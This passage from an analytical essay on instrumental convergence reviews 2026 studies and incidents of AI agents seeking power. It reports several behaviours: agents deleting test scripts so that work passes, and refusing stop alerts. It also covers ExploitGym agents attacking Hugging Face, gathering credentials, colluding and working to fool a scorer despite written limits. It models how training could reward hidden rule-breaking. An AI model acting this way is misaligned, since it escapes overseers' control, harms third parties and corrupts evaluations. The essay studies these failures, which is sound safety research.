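|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.8% | 1.03% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.5% | 0.78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.3% | 5.56% |
| GPT-5 mini | 3.7% | 0.28% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.8% | 1.54% |
| Grok 4 | 0.1% | 0.78% |
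| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

The two columns barely match. GPT-5 mini had by far the highest score for resources but almost the lowest overall rate, so the combined judge evidently did not count as power-seeking most of what the resource judge had marked. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest overall rate, but hardly any of it came from resources. It often finished one task and started the next on the list before receiving the instructions, guessing the task from its name. Azarm and colleagues attribute this to hallucination rather than strategy, and add that the model's rate would have been lower if they had scored hallucination separately.

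The rates could also be too low. The judges ignored unnecessary use of administrator rights where this was standard practice, although such access is a resource. The reviewers agreed with every harmless verdict they sampled, but the correction is based on the assumption that they would have agreed with all 2,749. When the researchers explicitly instructed Gemini 2.5 Pro to gain privileges and keep going when told to stop, the judge flagged all 40 runs. It can therefore recognise blatant power-seeking, but power-seeking without such orders would probably be less obvious.

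The threat of termination did not make power-seeking more common overall. The uncorrected rate was 2% with neither message, 1% with the threat alone and 2.1% with both. But the threat did change Claude Opus 4.6's behaviour. When its pass rate was just under 70%, it went back to repair jobs it had failed earlier and wrote that it was doing so to get above the limit. This looks like the coffee robot's reason for staying switched on, except that the prompt had told the model what would happen and how to avoid it.

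The difficulty of the job mattered more. The judge flagged 1% of the jobs that took five turns or fewer, and 8.7% of those that took 16 to 20. Part of this increase arises because longer jobs give a model more chances to do something excessive, with more than three times as many in a job of 18 turns as in a job of five. The rest fits the results with the blocked route, where models strayed mainly after the ordinary method had failed.

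Persistence seems to partly explain why some models cheat. Grok 4 Fast typically gave up on a hard job after four or five turns, finished at most 43% of its jobs, and never cheated on the tests. GPT-5.2 finished up to 75%. In one case, after failing for 15 turns to set up a server, it deleted the test script, much as an agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine had disabled the check for a fault. Azarm and colleagues suggest that models cheat only when they can see how the tests work, are under pressure to succeed and are unwilling to accept failure.

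Some models also refused to stop work when the researchers sent a security alert with the correct code. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected 60–70% of these alerts, and GPT-5.2 refused in about 40% of runs. The models said the alert might be fake, which is a more ordinary explanation than goal protection. Claude correctly pointed out that the alert had arrived as a user message and not through the system channel; the researchers could not send Claude models a system message mid-conversation. Azarm and colleagues scored these refusals separately from power-seeking.

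### What the agents in the Hugging Face attack were after

Both studies describe small numbers of brief lapses. A much larger case came from an ordinary evaluation in July 2026, when OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a security benchmark. Each agent had to use one specified flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. Many of the agents went far beyond what they were allowed to do, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

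Two researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' records. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 95% of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model and about 5% of GPT-5.6 Sol. The records include the reasoning the agents wrote as they worked, which makes them an unusually rich source of evidence about the agents' motives.

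The agents had already found a general way to work out the flags when they attacked Hugging Face, so finding the answers was not their main aim. They had read a paper about the benchmark and concluded from it that an automated scorer would check *how* each agent had got its flag and fail those that had cheated. Most of what they did afterwards was an attempt to learn about this scorer or to fool it. But OpenAI's version had no such check, and they could have submitted their flags days earlier and passed.

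The investigators had an AI model sort the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. An agent could have several motives.

| Motive in the agent's written reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Broader interest in shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
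| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Getting the program under test reset | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Wijk and colleagues did not have time to inspect these classifications closely and warn that there may be errors. The model GPT-5.6 Sol did most of their analysis, but it had taken part in the attack, and they often found its judgement poor. The figure of 66 is therefore only a rough indication.

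It also doesn't show how much each motive mattered. In the same analysis, the main motive was understanding the scorer for about 60% of agents and finding solutions or records for about 30%. That leaves about 10% for all other motives, so infrastructure and credentials must have been a secondary interest for most of the 66 agents.

Still, agents acted on this interest by working to get better internet access, building shared tools, and passing on credentials and methods that didn't help with their own tasks. In the investigators' paraphrase, one agent reasoned that generic capabilities could be useful to its "peer community". Many joined the attack without a clear account of how it would help them, looking only for something worth sharing. This is closer to what Omohundro and Bostrom described than anything in the two benchmarks, because the agents were gathering tools and access before they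 had a specific use for them.

The agents also resembled Bostrom's hypothetical agent whose goal is to make 32 paperclips. They had what they needed to succeed but could not be certain of it, so they kept gathering resources to improve their chances. At least one agent stopped, however. It dropped a planned final experiment on the scorer after noting that its evidence was already more than 90% convincing and that the experiment had a more than 10% chance of spoiling its own submission. If those figures were right, a maximiser would also have dropped the experiment.

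Other agents gave up their own chances of passing to help the rest. One with a large budget left agreed to end its run early so that others could learn from the result, and wrote, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." This is weak evidence of altruism, because the agent thought it would fail anyway, but it still fits poorly with the simplest description of these agents, that each wanted only to pass its own test.

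The agents' written objections seldom stopped them. Many noted that the attack was outside their task, and some asked whether it was ethical. One refused to take part, and another blocked a plan to email a researcher for access because it considered this manipulation. A more typical agent acknowledged that the attack was out of scope and then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

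### Generic capabilities or trained habits

Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, said in an interview (Dwarkesh Podcast, *Ajeya Cotra*) that the agents did many things for "broad, opportunistic, instrumental convergence-type reasons" rather than because they had a specific idea of how each would help them cheat. She gave their work on internet access as an example. She was also struck by how far ahead they planned. Six months or a year earlier, a typical case of cheating took a single agent a few minutes or hours, whereas these agents worked together on projects for about five days.

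Cotra (2026) goes further in *the hugging face attack surprised me*, writing that, compared with those earlier cases, the incident feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She offers this as a personal view, based on the agents' scale, cooperation and ambition. She also told the Dwarkesh Podcast that the agents barely thought about people. They made little effort to deceive people, and OpenAI quickly noticed a later group because it was so conspicuous. Omohundro would expect this lack of interest from a machine whose utility function leaves people out, but one would equally expect it from a system focused on a test.

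Other explanations focus on the test itself. ExploitGym's designers estimate that 30–40% of its tasks are impossible to solve in the intended way, and most of the agents that contacted one another had such tasks. Wijk and colleagues write that an impossible task leads agents to look widely for ways to cheat. The same thing happened on a smaller scale in *Instrumental Choices*, where blocking the official route raised the rate of shortcuts about ninefold. Cotra agrees, citing a biology task from OpenAI's own report in which the agent also broke out of its limits when a necessary tool was missing. She takes this as a sign that the impossibility of the tasks mattered more than the fact that they involved hacking.

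This explanation is compatible with instrumental convergence. A maximiser would also gather more resources when the direct route failed, because an agent with an easy task has little use for them. The tasks were impossible, so the incident shows what these agents did when they could not succeed honestly. It cannot be treated as typical, because most jobs can be done honestly.

Training is a more serious alternative explanation. According to Cotra, developers had trained the agents to be very persistent on tasks that look impossible. A researcher told the investigators that the agents had also learned to collaborate with other agents in certain cases. This might explain why they so readily acted on each other's requests, though the investigation did not pursue it. Cotra, describing OpenAI's report, said that training had apparently also rewarded some of the behaviours themselves, including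 attempts to get around restrictions. An agent might then seek network access without any thought of what it is for, like a smoker reaching for a cigarette, to use a comparison from the interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel.

Cotra replies that training could not have rewarded the whole plan, because nothing in training resembled the attack on Hugging Face. She thinks the agents had both habits and a general ability to plan, as people do. The records support her claim about planning, since the agents formed detailed theories about the scorer, tested them and changed course when a theory failed.

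The two explanations also overlap. If training rewarded agents for getting network access, that was presumably because access helped them with many tasks. Hibbard's Othello program learned its preference for open options in the same way. Goal Realization, the claim that certain means help with many goals, would then be true and would explain where the habit came from. But the agents would now seek access whether or not it was useful in a particular case, so usefulness would no longer reliably predict their behaviour.

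Taylor (2026) argues in *Misguided power-seeking* that reinforcement learning, and the human characters that models learn to imitate, may give models a tendency to seek power whether or not it is useful. Models can also be excellent at a well-defined job such as hacking but poor at judging whether it serves a larger plan. Taylor concludes that a model could successfully carry out dangerous actions as part of a plan for power that had no plausible chance of working, and that this risk may arise earlier than the risk from an AI that seeks power rationally.

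Taylor presents this as a possibility. The July attack resembles it in one respect: the agents did a great deal of skilled work to deceive a scorer that did not exist. However, they had evidence that the scorer existed, and many of their projects made sense given that belief. They were also trying to pass a test, not to rule anyone. If Taylor is right, Carlsmith's comparison offers less protection than it seems to. People could reduce an AI's chance of success to almost nothing, and it might still try because it had misjudged that chance or never considered it.

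Some writers object to the word "rogue" in descriptions of such incidents. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) calls it an unhelpful anthropomorphism. In Mapping Ignorance's *The ‘WarGames’ problem* (2026), Deven Desai, a professor of business law and ethics, argues that the word wrongly suggests the companies could have done little to prevent them. Desai writes that if nobody specifies the limits of what software may do, people should not be surprised when it pursues every option that leads to its goal.

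Desai is right about responsibility, and the explanation is close to Omohundro's, since an objective with no limits is an unconstrained utility function. But the explanation doesn't quite fit this case, because the agents did have limits. Their instructions restricted them to the specified flaw and stated that using anything else would mean failure. The agents discussed this rule at length and worked around it. Writing down a limit is evidently not enough if training has taught a system to prioritise the score over the limit.

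Arepo (2026), in *Instrumental convergence is incoherent*, argues more broadly that the thesis is too vague to have predicted anything, and criticises how people have used it to discuss the Hugging Face attack. This objection has some force against anyone who looks through the records and counts each stolen credential as a success for the theory, but less against a test whose prediction is stated in advance. In *Instrumental Choices*, the thesis gives a reason to expect more shortcuts when they are useful than when they are useless, and the result could have shown the opposite.

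### Why none of these is a test of a maximiser

The theory concerns agents with known and different final goals. Nobody knows the final goals of these models, or whether they have any, and it is also disputed whether AI systems maximise anything. The researchers knew only what the prompts asked for. A model that saves a training run in one task and balances a budget in another may have two goals, or it may have one, such as finishing whatever job it is given. If it has one, similar behaviour in all seven tasks would not be evidence about agents with different goals.

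The Hugging Face agents are an even narrower sample because they had the same kind of task and, in most cases, the same underlying model. Patel remarked that near-copies in near-identical circumstances are "like one guy". Sixty-six such agents with an interest in credentials are therefore closer to one observation than to 66. The investigators could not rerun the main model on a different or solvable task, so they had no comparison like the one between useful and useless shortcuts.

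Low rates of power-seeking are equally weak evidence against the theory. Developers train these models to follow rules, and Omohundro's claim was only about tendencies that nobody has counteracted. Most of the tasks were also short. A model with 25 turns to configure a server has little more reason to invest than the paperclip maker with three periods left. Azarm and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks may have been too brief for instrumental convergence to appear. Many of the agents in the July attack ran for days, and they built tools and infrastructure, as the growth model predicts. But those agents also differed in training and task difficulty, so it is impossible to say how much the extra time contributed.

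A cleaner experiment would train otherwise identical models towards different goals, give them plenty of time, and place within their reach a resource useful for every goal in one condition and for none in the other. The hard part would be finding out what goal each model had learned, because good behaviour in training can fit more than one goal, as the CoinRun agent showed. Researchers would need to know this before they could say that different goals had led to the same means.

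## What overlooked failures teach about judging alignment proposals

Until someone runs a cleaner experiment, people have to judge most alignment proposals by argument, often before anyone has built them. The designs and remedies described earlier show how well this has worked. The table lists nine of them and how long it took someone to describe each fault in writing.

| Proposal | What its designer relied on | Failure | Noticed by | Delay |
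|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eurisko, about 1980 | Good rules would earn credit | A rule claimed credit for others' work | Lenat | Found while it ran |
| Yudkowsky's machine without a goal, 1998 | A smarter mind would find the right goal | It had no reason to spare people | Fabulich in part, then Yudkowsky | 1 to 4 years |
| AIXI, 2000 | People would control the reward | It could take over the reward | Hutter in part, then Ring and Orseau | 7 to 11 years |
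| Hibbard's happiness machine, 2001 | It would learn to recognise happiness | It could mass-produce tiny smiling faces | Yudkowsky | 5 years |
| Gödel machine, 2003 | Proof that each rewrite raises utility | It could prove that it should tamper with its own inputs | Ring and Orseau | 8 years |
| Utility indifference, 2010 | Compensation for being shut down | It had no reason to keep the switch working | Soares and colleagues, including Armstrong | 5 years |
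| Quantilizers, 2015 | A trusted range of ordinary actions | Many small choices could add up to a disaster | Taylor | None |
| Off-switch game, 2016 | Uncertainty about what people want | It could leave out something people want | Soares and colleagues, then Carey | Warning came a year earlier |
| Attainable utility preservation (AUP), 2019 | A penalty for gaining or losing abilities | It could build a helper to act for it | Armstrong | About 1 year |

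Most of these designers relied on something true. A Gödel machine with true axioms does rewrite itself only when this raises its expected utility, and a robot that is unsure what people want does have a reason to wait for them. The failures came from things the arguments didn't cover, such as who controls the inputs or what a second machine might do.

Only Lenat and Taylor found the listed fault on their own, and Lenat had a running program to watch. The other designers had at most a proof, a small simulation or a description, and someone else usually had to ask what would happen in cases it didn't cover.

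The delays seem to get shorter after 2010, perhaps because more people were looking, but the trend may only appear because the table can't include faults that nobody has noticed yet. A fault in a 2019 proposal that takes ten years to notice, for example, would be missing. The dates also show when someone wrote a fault down, and others may have seen it sooner.

### Yudkowsky's three diagnoses

Yudkowsky has given general names to the mistakes behind several of these cases. He calls an unforeseen optimum, such as the odd fleets that Eurisko designed for *Traveller*, an "unforeseen maximum". Besides the smiling faces, he cites Schmidhuber's proposal at a 2009 conference that an AI should value progress in compressing its sensory data. A scientist who discovers a law of nature can replace many observations with a short formula, so Schmidhuber expected such an AI to do science and make art.

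Yudkowsky suggested from the audience that the AI would instead build a device that encrypts a very regular string of digits and then reveals the key. Suppose the string is a million ones and the key is 256 bits long. Until the key appears, the AI needs about a million bits to store the data because they look random. Afterwards it needs only a few hundred. If the device did this every second, the AI would make more progress by its own measure than it ever could by studying physics, but it would learn nothing about the world.

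Schmidhuber's examples were all good activities that would score well. A goal under which good activities score well can still be very bad, because a maximiser pursues whatever scores *best*.

Designers who do foresee a bad plan may add a penalty for it. Yudkowsky warns that the agent will then choose the "nearest unblocked strategy", the plan most like the forbidden one that escapes the penalty. Suppose an agent can make 1,000 paperclips by seizing a steelworks, 990 by tricking the owner into signing it over, 970 by bribing the managers to divert the steel, and 300 by buying steel honestly. If the designers forbid seizure, the agent will trick the owner instead, which makes only ten fewer paperclips and still takes the steelworks from the owner. To get the honest plan, the designers have to block every plan that makes more than 300 paperclips, including any that only the agent has thought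 of.

Penalising something broad works better than forbidding a list of acts. AUP's penalty was very broad, but Armstrong's robot still got around it by building a helper.

The "security mindset" is a habit of thought that Yudkowsky borrows from the security expert Bruce Schneier. Schneier's example is a toy ant farm that came with a card. The buyer posted the card to the company, which sent back a tube of live ants. Most people are surprised that ants can travel by post, but a security expert notices that the company will send live ants to any address written on the card.

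In *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), Yudkowsky distinguishes the security mindset from ordinary caution, which means adding a defence against each attack one can imagine. A cautious engineer might encrypt a file of passwords, while a better one would store only scrambled versions that can be used to check a password but not to recover it. The second design depends on fewer assumptions, so fewer things can go wrong.

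Yudkowsky already held part of this view in 2001. *Creating Friendly AI* says that programmers should remain "professionally paranoid" about the dangers of such a system, however reassuring its behaviour has been.

The comparison with security has a limit, though. A bank's engineers assume the worst because thieves look for weak points. An AI system looks for weak points in its own restrictions only if it has some reason to get past them, and people disagree about whether trained systems will have such a reason. Assuming the worst is most useful where a designer claims a guarantee, because a guarantee has to hold in the worst case.

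### Five questions to ask of a proposal

The cases in the table suggest five questions:

1. *What does the stated goal rank highest?* Hibbard's design seemed to work as long as one imagined a machine that could get smiles only by pleasing people.
2. *Does a limit survive uncertainty?* An agent that needs only 32 paperclips can go on checking them forever.
3. *Does the restriction bind successors and helpers?* AUP's penalty applied to what the robot itself could do.
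4. *Does the system gain by weakening its own safeguard?* AIXI could gain by taking over the reward that was supposed to control it.
5. *Who outside the proposal's authors has tried to break it?* Armstrong found the helper problem in a design by other people, and a team found the main fault in his.

Good answers to all five questions would not prove that a proposal is safe, because the questions come from known failures and will miss any kind that nobody has seen.

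They also need some changes for a trained language model, which has no written utility function that someone could read to work out what it ranks highest. The nearest substitute is to ask which behaviour would have scored best in training, but the answer shows only what training may have strengthened. Turner came to stress that a system does not necessarily want the reward it was trained on.

The next three questions still apply, but researchers have to answer them by experiment. They can give a model a limit and make it hard to tell whether it has met the limit. They can also let it delegate work to a second model, or put a monitor within its reach. The agents in the July attack on Hugging Face did badly on the uncertainty question because they spent days on a scorer they could not be sure about. The question about outsiders needs no change.

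The first question may become more relevant over time. In AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Katja Grace argues that an agent with inconsistent preferences has an incentive to reform them, so a system that began without a clear goal could drift towards having one. She accepts that people might be able to build capable systems without coherent goals if they tried hard, but argues that this may not happen if nobody tries.

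### Microsoft's draft code of conduct

In September 2026 Microsoft AI, the Microsoft division that builds the company's own models, published a draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* for them. The code begins from the premise that "people matter more than AI", as quoted by the software developer Reece (2026). Revell (2026) reports in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* that the 37-page code is meant to guide the development of models from 2027.

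Microsoft's draft AI code of conduct forbids its models to resist shutdown or hide their reasoning (Bishop, 2026, *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown*). It ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task (THE Journal, September 2026, *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*). A model must fail at a task rather than work around the rules.

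The ranking fits what the company had said before. Microsoft AI's *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* says the aim is AI "within limits" that tends to specialise in particular fields, and rejects "an unbounded and unlimited entity with high degrees of autonomy". Albergotti (2025), in *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge*, reports that the company was willing to give up some capability for the sake of control.

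An alignment proposal that ranks human control highest could mean two things. It could treat control as a limit, so that a model may do any task that leaves people in control, or as a goal, so that a model should always prefer a little more control to any amount of finished work. Suppose a model can do its job with a 99.9% chance that its operators keep full control, or raise that chance to 99.91% by abandoning the job and guarding the off switch. The model does the job if control is a limit, but guards the switch if control is a goal. In the second case, it might next look for ways to stop people from giving up control voluntarily.

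The rule about failing at tasks is clearly a boundary, and it addresses the situation in which models have behaved worst, when they can't finish a task honestly. But the July agents also had a written rule against what they did, so the effect of this one depends largely on how Microsoft uses the text in training.

**Uncertainty.** A model that has to accept shutdown may not know whether a shutdown command is real. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected most of the security alerts in *SysAdmin* because it thought they might be fake. Let *p* be the probability that a command is real, let L be the harm of ignoring a real one, and let W be the harm of obeying a fake one. The model should stop if

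p × L > (1 − p) × W

If ignoring a real command to stop and obeying a fake one are equally harmful, the model should stop only when the command is more likely real than fake. If ignoring a real command is a thousand times worse, the model should stop whenever the chance that the command is real is above about 0.1%.

Ranking control above unfinished work therefore implies that a model should stop at almost any plausible command. That is probably right for an office assistant, although it lets anyone who can send a plausible message stop the model. If the model were running a hospital's equipment, W would include harm to patients as well as unfinished work, so ranking control above tasks would no longer be enough to decide whether it should stop.

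Hennis (2026) points out in *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second* that Microsoft's AI code of conduct applies to the company's own models but not to the other models it hosts. Hennis writes for a firm that sells training in AI governance, so it has a commercial interest in such gaps, but this one matters. If a customer runs one of Microsoft's models alongside another company's, and the first passes a job to the second, the second may take a shortcut that the first would have refused. A rule can close this gap by making a model answerable for whatever it delegates, just as a manager can't avoid a rule against bribery by hiring someone to pay the bribes. The rule should also cover any model that a Microsoft model helps to train.

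**Weakening the safeguard.** The ban on hidden reasoning protects people's ability to see why a model acts. Whether a model gains by breaking the ban depends on how training is scored. Suppose a model gets 1 point for finishing a task, loses 1 if graders catch it breaking a rule, and gets 0 for admitting it failed. Graders catch 80% of the violations the model reasons about openly and 20% of those it keeps out of its written reasoning.

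| What the model does when the task is impossible by the rules | Average score |
|---|---|
| Breaks a rule and reasons about it openly | −0.6 |
| Breaks a rule and hides the reasoning | 0.6 |
| Admits that it failed | 0 |

Training of this kind would reinforce hidden violations, even though the rules forbid both the violations and hiding them. It would favour honesty only if graders caught more than half of the hidden violations, or if admitting failure earned more than 0.6 points. Even with the right rules, training can produce the wrong behaviour if the people who design the scoring don't account for this.

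**Outside attempts to break it.** Microsoft AI opened the draft to public consultation, which is more than most designers in the table did, but early comments don't test it as attempts to break it would. Reece, for example, wrote that he liked it so far and was still reading. According to THE Journal, Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, so nobody could test a model trained on it. Critics could still look for cases where two of the rules conflict, or where a model could obey every sentence and still do harm. Once such a model exists, outsiders will need access to it and enough time to try tasks that it can't complete honestly.

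### What a list of failures leaves out

The table lists only failures, so it can't show how often proposals fail. It would contain the same nine entries whether researchers had made ten proposals in that time or a thousand. Readers who overlook this could also learn to reject every proposal.

Only one of the nine faults, Eurisko's, appeared in a running program. The others are faults that imagined machines would have, and some of these machines, such as AIXI, are impossible to build. AIXI would take control of its reward, which is a good reason not to treat its formula as a plan for safe AI, but weak evidence about how a language model that helps people with spreadsheets would behave.

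People forget failed warnings too. In the late 1990s Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology to destroy humanity unless a superintelligence arrived first, and more than 25 years later neither has happened. His criticism of Hibbard's 2001 design became much better known than the 2004 revision that answered part of it. Critics also told many stories about machines that took instructions too literally, but current language models usually understand what people mean. A fair record would list warnings alongside proposals and show how both turned out.

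Ordinary success is also easy to overlook because people rarely write about it. In *Instrumental Choices*, models completed or attempted the task without the shortcut in nearly 95% of runs. These runs don't show how a much more capable system would behave, but they are evidence about what training can do, so someone judging a proposal based on training should count them.

### Counting possible goals

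Some warnings rest on how many dangerous goals there could be. *Counting arguments in AI safety* describes the argument that if there are many more Xs than Ys, and no strong reason to expect a Y, we are much more likely to get an X. For example, a superintelligence could have any of a vast number of goals, and only a few are compatible with human survival, so it will probably have one of the others.

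Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reject an argument that Carlsmith discussed about "schemers", AI systems that pretend to share people's aims so that they can later escape and gain power. The argument is that a schemer could have almost any final goal, whereas a well-behaved system has to have a benign one, so there seem to be more ways to be a schemer. Belrose and Pope answer that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't learn anything.

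Suppose a network has to learn a rule that gives a yes or no for each of the 1,024 combinations of ten switches, and it is trained on the right answers for 100 of them. There are 2^924 ways to answer the rest, and only one is entirely right. Nearly all the others get about half of the unseen combinations wrong, so if every way were equally likely, the network would do no better than guessing. Real networks often do much better because training heavily favours some patterns over others.

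This is a strong objection to treating all goals as equally likely. It applies, for example, to the 90% figure in Krakovna and Kramar's work on shutdown.

One reply is that networks did often memorise their examples and fail on new ones until engineers learned to prevent it. Nobody yet knows which methods prevent scheming, so success in preventing memorisation doesn't show that preventing scheming will be easy. This is fair, but it replaces the count with a question about training methods. The CoinRun experiments suggest that such questions can be answered, because agents were much less likely to ignore the coin if researchers had moved it in even a small share of the training levels.

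Instrumental convergence also depends less on counting than the argument about schemers does. The probability that a system will pursue some means, such as avoiding shutdown, is

P(means) = Σ P(goal) × P(means | goal)

Suppose a system could have one of four kinds of goal, and each kind gives it a 90% chance of avoiding shutdown. The overall chance is then 90%, however likely each kind is. But if one of the four is instead a goal of obeying people, which gives no chance of avoiding shutdown, the overall chance depends heavily on how likely that goal is. It is 67.5% if all four kinds are equally likely, and 4.5% if training produces the obedient goal 95% of the time.

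Yudkowsky uses the first kind of case when he imagines finding a huge alien machine strung with superconducting cables. We could tell that someone had designed it without knowing what it was for, because so many purposes would lead to a machine like that. Belrose and Pope's objection has little force against this inference, but much more against a prediction about a system whose developers are trying to produce the one kind of goal that breaks the pattern.

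The questions about proposals don't need a count either. Someone who asks what Hibbard's machine would rank highest is examining one stated goal.

### Whether instrumental convergence is an armchair prediction

Arepo's October 2026 essay uses the table's lesson to question the instrumental convergence thesis itself. If clever people so often go wrong when they reason about machines that don't exist, they may have gone wrong here too. Arepo calls the thesis an armchair prediction, made without observation, and holds that such predictions usually fail.

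*Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a reply to Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares, makes the related complaint that their case for catastrophe leans on an analogy with evolution and offers no "testable theory that can be falsified with data". It asks for a theory that has already done well on evidence people can collect, which doesn't require anyone to produce a hostile superintelligence first.

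*Instrumental Choices* tested the weaker claim that a system is more likely to take a resource when the resource is useful. The claim held, but this is not very surprising, since many theories of goal-directed behaviour would predict the same. A riskier prediction would be that models trained towards different goals, with plenty of time and no training against gathering resources, will gather more than their tasks need. If they didn't, supporters of instrumental convergence should become less confident. Supporters should also say beforehand what would count as such training, because otherwise they could use Omohundro's "unless explicitly counteracted" to excuse any result.

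Arepo's objection also applies to optimists. The claims that a particular machine would find the right goal by itself and that people would control the reward were armchair predictions too. If reasoning about unbuilt machines is unreliable, a designer's argument that a proposal is safe deserves as much suspicion as a critic's argument that it is dangerous.

The stronger claim, that advanced AI systems will gather power until people lose control of them, has no such answer. Nobody has observed a system capable of this, and results from weaker systems could fit either outcome. Someone impressed by how often such forecasts fail has good reason to give this one a low probability, but how low depends on which past forecasts they compare it with.

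Still, an argument can refute a guarantee without an experiment, because one possible counterexample is enough. Armstrong showed in this way that a robot with AUP's penalty could avoid it by building a helper. He would have needed a great deal of evidence to show that real robots would do so. Similarly, a critic of Microsoft's draft could show today that a rule has a loophole, but would have to wait for a trained model to find out whether the model uses it.
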